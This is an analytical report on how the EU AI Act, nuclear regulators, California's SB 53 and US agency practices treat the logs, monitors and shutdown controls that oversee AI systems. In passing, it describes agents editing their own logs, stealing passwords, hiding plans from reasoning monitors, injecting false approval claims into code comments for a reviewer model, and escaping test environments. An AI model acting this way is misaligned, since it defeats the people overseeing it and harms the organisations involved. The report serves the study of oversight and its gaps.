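| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | How many events may be missing, and how soon someone must notice |
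| 14 | Provider | Let overseers detect anomalies, override outputs and bring the system to a safe stop | How fast alerts and stops must work, and how often they may fail |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Which level is appropriate |
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system covering design control, testing, record-keeping and incident reports | How much testing each part needs |
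| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Whether to keep a second copy, and where |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers with enough authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | How often overseers must look, and how reliable their tools must be |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring of systems already on the market, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. For all three uses, the Act requires only a degree of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, whereas an engineer using IEC 61508 might assign different safety integrity levels to a live feed and a later archive.

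If logging stopped for two weeks on a high-risk system and nobody noticed, about 8% of a six-month record would be missing. A regulator could well find a breach of the duty to record events, but Article 12 does not specifically require an alarm for a stopped log. North American grid operators, by contrast, must have an alarm that alerts them when their alarm software stops working.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough for some late discoveries. OpenAI found its agent's access to an Australian health portal at least six weeks after the event, so a six-month archive would have preserved the evidence. But after the Buncefield explosion, investigators recommended keeping records for at least a year, with copies on and off the site. Providers and deployers must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though they have to judge for themselves whether it does.

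Article 14 takes a graded approach in principle, since oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But the Act doesn't define levels like SIL 1 to 4, so two providers whose systems pose the same risks could reach different conclusions about how dependable an alert channel should be.

Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is worthwhile, but similar training did not help the students Skitka studied notice what their automated aid had missed.

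Remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, has much more specific rules. Its logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. In general, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This guards against false matches but doesn't cover faces that the system failed to match.

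Article 15 comes closest to a reliability requirement. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, backups or fail-safe plans. Providers must also protect the system against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its behaviour. An AI agent that edits its own log is not obviously a third party. A regulator might treat the edit as a fault that the provider should have prevented, but nothing in Article 15 directly requires providers to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it.

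The amended Article 17(2) lets providers scale their quality management effort to the size of their organisation, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. Nuclear and military standards instead scale effort mainly to the importance of the function. A ten-person company may reasonably need less paperwork than a large one, but a failure in its alert channel can be just as dangerous.

Leaving out fixed assurance levels is defensible, because the same articles cover exam scoring, border control and medical devices, and no single table of failure rates would suit them all. Article 9 also requires providers to run a risk management process, which may show that a particular log or alert needs exceptional care. Without a common scale, though, buyers cannot compare providers' claims, and regulators have to argue about what was "appropriate" in each case.

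The Act is more helpful on updates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, reproduces the definition of a "substantial modification". The definition covers changes to the system's purpose, as well as changes that affect compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. A provider that plans for regular updates to its detector in that assessment, with tests for each one, may therefore avoid a new assessment every time. This partly answers the objection that strict rules delay fixes.

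### An AI monitor on a machine's safety stop

A factory robot might stop when someone breaks a light beam around it. An AI monitor could read sensors on the beam and the brake, and warn maintenance staff if the robot takes too long to stop.

The monitor meets the purpose test, since the European Commission gives a very similar example of AI that uses sensors to supervise, in real time, a component performing a safety function. Whether it is high-risk then depends on third-party assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation lists machines and components with special assessment procedures, including some safety components that use machine learning. The Commission considers that products on that list meet the third-party assessment condition.

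Until July 2026, the Act's logging and oversight articles were due to apply directly to such a monitor. The European Union has since moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products listed there. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 14 and 15 and those on quality management, log retention by providers, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

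That list does not include the deployer's duties under Article 26. The manufacturer would have to keep the logs it controls, but the Omnibus does not oblige the Commission to give the factory, as deployer, the same duty. That omission could matter after an accident if the logs exist only on the factory's computers.

The new requirements will apply to the AI monitor, which will need its own logs and human oversight arrangements. The light beam and brake are conventional equipment, and engineers can already grade their safety function with the method that assigned SIL 2 to the machine with the rotating blade. The Act classifies the monitor only as high-risk or not, regardless of whether the robot could kill someone or break a finger.

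If the manufacturer replaced the AI with a simple timer that raises an alarm when the robot takes longer than half a second to stop, the timer would do the same job. But it almost certainly wouldn't be an AI system, so the high-risk rules would not apply to it. Machinery law would still apply, and the timer is much easier to verify. In this case, it does little harm that the Act's rules depend on the kind of technology used, and this may encourage manufacturers to choose the simpler checker.

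### A conventional log store

A log store that only saves each event with its time is not an AI system either, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission notes that software outside that definition cannot be high-risk. The log store is therefore not high-risk, even if a monitor reads every entry and could detect nothing without it.

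The Act applies indirectly to a log store that serves a high-risk AI system. The provider cannot meet Article 12 or Article 19 with a store that loses events or deletes them after a month. The provider's duty under Article 15 to make the AI system robust also covers any log writer built into it. The Act places weaker requirements on a separate store that the deployer bought for other purposes, because the deployer's main duty is to keep whatever logs it controls.

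Providers often buy logging tools from other companies. Article 25(4), which the Omnibus amended, requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to giving the provider the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this includes much logging software. A provider that uses an exempt tool has to find out for itself how the tool fails.

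Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may set security requirements for a log store sold as a product. That would help against tampering, though a secure store can still run out of disk space without triggering an alert.

The AI Act's high-risk rules would generally not apply to a conventional log store used with a coding agent. Machinery law, which covers the timer on the robot, doesn't cover the store either, so the company has to set the store's assurance level itself.

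### A monitor for a hiring model

A company uses an AI model to rank job applicants. A second AI program watches the rankings and alerts a manager if, for example, the share of women on the shortlists suddenly drops.

The ranking model is high-risk under Annex III. Legal 500 lists candidate ranking among the typical examples and adds that this does not necessarily change if a human signs off on the final decision. Under the Commission's draft, the classification depends on the system's actual influence on employment decisions.

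The safety-component tests do not help to classify the monitor, because discrimination is not in itself a danger to health, safety or property, and hiring software is not an Annex I product. The answer depends on how the company uses the monitor:

- If the provider sells it as part of the ranking system, the Act's duties apply to the combined system, including the monitor.
- If it is separate and only reports overall patterns to a manager, it has little direct influence on any applicant and is probably not high-risk.
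- If it automatically reorders the shortlist or removes candidates, it influences decisions about individuals and is probably high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The exemption for these tools mainly covers checks on assessments that people have already completed, so it may not fit a monitor that watches another AI model. It does not apply if the monitor profiles individual applicants. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see it.

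The separate monitor is the most troubling of the three. It may be the company's only way to learn that its model was rejecting qualified women, yet the Act probably places no separate requirements on it. The ranking model's provider still has to make effective oversight possible, and the deployer has to monitor the model. A regulator could ask either of them how they expected to notice discrimination. But the Act sets no limit on how many cases the monitor may miss, and for most Annex III systems the provider assesses its own compliance.

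A bias monitor may also need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An investigator may then be unable to repeat the calculation behind an earlier alert. Keeping the overall totals, the alert and the monitor's version would preserve some of the evidence without keeping each person's ethnicity.

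### The new dates

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, such as the hiring model, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products under Annex I. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The European Union said the main reasons for the postponement were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

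If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 with a poor logger could therefore remain on sale with the same logger. Its provider might hesitate to redesign the logging, since a large enough change would bring the whole system under the Act. Frequent changes to the AI model may end the exemption sooner. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

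### The two logging standards

Standards will have to supply much of the detail that the articles leave out. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited this standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, so providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17.

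Two further standards deal with logging. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for recording events in AI systems. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared way to structure the records). Companies are meant to use it together with a risk management process. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage.

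Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" means the standard is a draft). iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging. The draft is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that put AI systems on the market or into service. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that it went to national members for comment in May 2026. It was still unfinished in October.

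A standard for all sectors is unlikely to set one reliability level for every log, and its stated scope does not mention levels. It could still require providers to state what data their loggers may lose, how the loggers detect gaps and who can alter entries, which would help buyers compare products and choose a suitable one.

Dividing the standards work by subject may leave a gap between logging and oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for standards. A list of standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, has logging as part 1 of the European framework and human oversight as part 3. An alert channel takes an event from the log to a person, so each drafting group could assume that the other was covering it. Someone needs to check the drafts against a complete oversight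 chain, from the recorded event to a stop function that works.

WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) says company representatives dominate the committees because few public-interest groups can spare the time and expertise. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, has an interest in this argument and is itself commenting on logging requirements. But company representatives have a reason to keep the requirements light, because their companies would pay for a demanding logging standard. Companies also have the most experience of how logs fail in practice, so excluding them would make the standard worse.

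WITNESS expects the remaining standards by early 2027. That would leave providers of hiring models less than a year to adapt their logs before December, and many will have to choose a design before they know what the standard requires.

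## How nuclear regulators and frontier AI rules treat monitors and logs

Nuclear regulators grade instruments by what operators need them for, and they are now considering what should happen when an AI produces the readings or controls the equipment. Newer rules apply to companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The nuclear work gives more detail on why some monitors deserve little trust, while the newest frontier guidance does more to protect monitors from the agents they watch.

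### Three kinds of monitor

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) to help it decide how to regulate AI. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, completed the report in March. The report is advice to ONR and places no duty on any nuclear site.

Adelard expects AI components to fail sometimes and doubts that engineers can become as confident in them as in conventional equipment. A site operator using AI must therefore show that the AI's failures are harmless, that other parts of the system prevent the harm, or that the AI removes bigger risks than it adds. Monitors are one way to prevent the harm, and Adelard sorts them by whether they track the AI's surroundings, its internal state or its outputs.

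An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in the conditions its designers intended. For an AI that recognises objects in photographs, those conditions may include certain lighting. A program can easily check that a temperature is within limits, but it may be unable to check whether a photograph meets a description of the lighting. A monitor can instead look for photographs that differ from the AI's training data, but it then depends on that data too and has many of the same assurance problems as the AI. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors at present. A site might do better to install more lamps and check the light level with conventional equipment.

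A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs that it is uncertain or under strain. Many AI components produce a confidence value, but Adelard warns engineers not to treat this as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. If a detector reports 99% confidence, for example, a company should not assume a 1% failure rate for it when calculating the reliability of the oversight chain. Almost all health monitors are part of the AI or depend on its outputs, so they inherit many of the AI's assurance problems.

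A behaviour monitor checks outputs against fixed limits, such as the range of safe positions for a cooling valve, and does not have to calculate the best position. Tighter limits are easier to check but remove some of the benefit of using AI. Adelard recommends an operating range in which the system is both safe and effective. The boundary of the effective part can be hard to find, because an AI may work well in most of the range and fail at isolated points.

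In the coding-agent example, the network gate is a behaviour monitor. Activation probes and monitors that read a model's chain of thought are closest to health monitors. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was less useful to monitors than that of an earlier model, which illustrates the inheritance problem. Probes have an advantage over a model's own confidence value because their developers can test them separately on known cases, but those tests apply only to one version of the model. According to Adelard, changes to an AI's data or training alter its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict.

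Every monitor also needs a plan for what happens after it detects a problem. A conventional backup can rarely do the AI's job, so Adelard expects a person to take over in most cases. This brings back the weaknesses of human overseers, who may have had little to do until the alarm.

Autonomy makes monitoring harder. If nobody can judge in advance whether a planned sequence of actions is safe, a monitor can react only after the system has entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where it has no safety significance or where outside constraints limit what it can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

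### When the AI only writes the log

A site could avoid much of this work by showing that its AI cannot affect any safety function. Adelard's example is an AI that only produces logs or diagnostics, perhaps by finding trends in recorded data. Such an AI has no connection to the controls, so it might seem to need no safety grade.

Adelard points out that an operator still interprets the AI's output and may act on it. Suppose the AI reads the vibration records of a cooling pump and reports no unusual trend. The operator postpones an inspection, and the pump fails a week later. The AI's report influenced the decision to leave the pump in service, even though the AI did not control the pump.

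A site would have to examine this indirect route very carefully before claiming that the AI is independent of safety. Adelard holds the operator ultimately responsible for any conclusions drawn from the logs, so the operator has to know that an AI generated them and understand how to interpret them. The site would also have to identify everything the AI could do, which is probably impossible for an AI with much autonomy.

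The same reasoning applies when a company gives its engineer an AI-written summary of what a coding agent did overnight. The log might record every command correctly while the summary omits that the agent stole a password. If the engineer reads only the summary, it is part of the oversight chain, and its errors matter as much as the monitor's. A conventional program that stores the commands unchanged is much easier to verify than an AI that summarizes them.

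Telling the engineer that an AI wrote the summary is necessary but probably not enough. Adelard acknowledges that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no sign of error. In Skitka's experiments, students who received a general warning that the aid could fail still overlooked events it had missed. A company could have someone compare a sample of summaries with the original entries, which would at least show how often the summaries omit something important.

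Adelard says human oversight is mainly meant to prevent, control or recover from AI failures in time, and secondarily to support later investigation. But it expects that people may be able to oversee highly autonomous AI only by reviewing logs, studying trends and doing periodic audits, which would raise the grade of the log archive.

Adelard generally wants a graded approach, with human oversight proportionate to the risk if the AI fails. It lists the requirements for monitoring autonomous AI as a subject for further research, so ONR does not yet have a scale to adopt.

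### The American review of nuclear rules

In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing whether its rules were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute prepared the resulting report, which appeared in October 2024. The report covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and, according to the NRC, found the current framework generally sufficient.

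Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a set of slides by an NRC data scientist, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides, or about one in seven. The gaps fall into eight categories, including two that are relevant to oversight equipment, "periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting" and "software for critical applications". Dennis does not explain in the slides what is missing in either category or set an assurance level for AI monitors.

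Another category, "implied manual actions", seems to concern guides that assume a person does the work. For example, a rule that staff must inspect a gauge every week may assume that they would also notice a strange noise nearby. An AI that reads the gauge could follow the rule exactly but miss the noise.

The Southwest Research Institute recommended new guidance on testing AI for rare events and on building fail-safe design and detection into safety systems. It found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps. NRC staff then considered nine ways to respond and preferred various kinds of guidance. Their least favoured options included relying on those standards, writing new regulations and making no changes. Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

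If the framework stays largely as it is, an AI that produces a reading operators need during an accident would presumably fall into the same category as any other instrument that does so. The grade would still depend on the function, but the harder problem of proving that a learned system meets the requirements would remain.

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. The NRC describes it as guiding principles for safe and secure use, so it is useful background but does not require any particular monitor or log.

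### Europe's code and California's law

The rules for frontier models apply to developers, wherever their models are used. In Europe, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to assessing and reducing risks of large-scale harm, watching for new risks after a model's release and reporting serious incidents.

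The chapter lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, so a signatory may choose others. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, so in practice signatories have to test them. The chapter also mentions defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards, but only as an example of an emerging technique.

Signatories must define risk tiers, which describe how dangerous a model could be, mostly based on its capabilities. The tiers do not grade the monitor, so a provider could place a model in its highest tier and still decide for itself how often the monitor may fail, as long as it can justify the remaining risk.

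California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, legally requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The law does not directly require companies to run a live monitor, test one, or meet an assurance level.

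It does require a developer to report an incident in which a model deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A monitor that stops because its disk is full would not meet this definition. A successful deception might also go unreported for some time, because the developer has to discover it first.

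Because developers must follow their own frameworks, a company that promises to test its monitors every week has to do so. But a company can reduce this duty by promising less. The law is also aimed at very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $5 million theft of customer passwords in the coding-agent example would be far below that.

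### The ten American practices

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published much more specific advice on monitors. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" because President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

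*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the advice followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies therefore tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They recommend a network gate like the one in the coding-agent example, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs.

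*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, says that to detect problems, companies should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, including the agent's reasoning as well as its outputs. If an agent hides its plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning, a network monitor may still detect the data leaving.

The agencies also want companies to prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs, a safeguard missing from the older safety schemes.

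An agent with no access to its monitor can still influence it through the text the monitor reads. For example, it might use a code comment to tell the reviewer model that an engineer has already approved a file transfer. The agencies advise companies to assume that an agent's outputs may contain such attacks, and to have humans and AI systems try to defeat the monitors before an agent does.

Companies should also use canaries, which reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits. A canary could be a fake password file that no legitimate task requires, with an alarm that goes off whenever anything opens it. The alarm can be a few lines of conventional code and should rarely go off by mistake. It will miss an agent that steals only real passwords, so it works best alongside a broader detector.

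### When the monitor stops

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend companies have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. This comes close to a rule that an agent must halt whenever its monitor stops working. But a company's policy could let an engineer wait until morning to shut the agent down, so the advice would be more useful if it set a maximum delay.

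Before restarting an agent after an incident, companies should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work. National Law Review adds that companies should check that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, as OpenAI did with its July incident.

The logs should be time-stamped, resistant to tampering and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, including its reasoning and use of tools. After an incident, the company should also keep records of actions that its controls blocked, as far as the investigation requires. Blocked actions can be especially informative. For example, ten blocked attempts to reach an outside server may show an agent's persistence better than one successful attempt.

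National Law Review warns that keeping so much data may conflict with a company's deletion schedules and privacy duties, and advises resolving the conflict before an incident. A company that waits may have already deleted the log entries it needs.

A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's controls. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a monitor is down for six hours after a crash while a powerful agent happens to behave well, the company could reasonably record a near-miss, although the agencies do not explicitly say whether such an outage counts. Counting these outages would help a company estimate how often its monitors fail silently, which few companies can do now.

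### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

The practices also raise the problem of using one AI to watch another. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models in test environments. People cannot read all the data involved. Johnson says the guidance cautions companies against relying solely on AI monitors, but the passage quoted in support is about having both humans and AI systems test the controls.

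The agencies are more definite about investigations after an incident. They say humans should verify the key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. A model from a different family is less likely to miss the same things as the original, though two companies may train their models on much of the same material.

Independent auditors should assess the monitoring too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, the heads of six AI companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and report the results to a board committee. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies do not have to publish the audits.

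The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's test of whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This test is weak without a performance target, because a monitor designed to catch 60% of thefts would pass while missing the other 40%.

### What the frontier rules leave open

| Document | Does it call for monitoring? | Must companies test or protect the monitoring? | Does it set a level for monitors? |
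|---|---|---|---|
| EU code's safety chapter, voluntary | Yes after release, but live monitoring of inputs and outputs is optional | Safeguards must withstand attacks, while protection from the model itself is only an example | No |
| California's SB 53, binding | Not directly | No, but developers must report some deceptive attacks on monitoring | No |
| Ten US practices, voluntary | Yes, at several layers | Yes, both | No |
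| White House accord, voluntary | Yes | An internal team and an outside auditor must check it, with no specific protection from agents | No |

The missing level matters in practice. Two companies with identical monitors could both say they test them, as the ten practices advise, even if one simulates a theft every day and the other every three months. If each monitor failed silently once a year, the first would be down about 0.14% of the time and the second about 12%.

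Regulators have good reasons not to set one number for all monitors, since nobody has the failure data to justify it, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices. But a rule could set a time limit for alert channels and shutdown controls without requiring a specific miss rate from a detector.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI, which could lead it to update its log-management guidance. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. That would support a time limit for automatic stops, but NIST has not announced one.

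Many users of AI agents also fall outside the main audience for these rules. The EU code and SB 53 are for developers of the most capable models, and the ten practices are primarily for companies that train or test such agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy the agents, and the NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices. These documents would therefore give a software company that runs someone else's coding agent overnight useful advice on protecting its log, but would not require the company to follow it.

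The courts could change that. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company designed or deployed its AI reasonably. The prediction comes from lawyers who advise companies on such risks, and courts don't have to accept it. If they do, a company that let an agent edit its own log could struggle to defend that choice after an accident.

### Levels that grade the audit

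*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of frontier AI companies. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide in its findings. They do not describe how dependable a monitor is, so they are not equivalent to the SIL scale, although their name makes the two easy to confuse.

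At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which reflects the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

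Suppose auditors with access to a company's internal records find that its monitor misses 30% of simulated thefts. The audit might qualify for AAL-2, but the monitor would not meet even SIL 1. Another company might have an excellent monitor and no audit. A buyer who saw "AAL-2" in a sales brochure would know how thorough the audit was, but would still need its results to judge the monitor.

The proposal is nevertheless relevant to assurance levels for monitors, because an AAL would show outsiders how far an assessment relied on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because evaluating one component alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about the overall risk. For example, an evaluation of only OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors could have been misleading, because OpenAI was not running them on its July evaluations.

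They also argue that audit findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. A monitor that changes every week would therefore need automatic checks between full audits. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. However, they admit that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, which goes against that interest. Because of this limit, an outside auditor cannot yet rule out that a company has demonstrated a better monitor than the one it normally runs.
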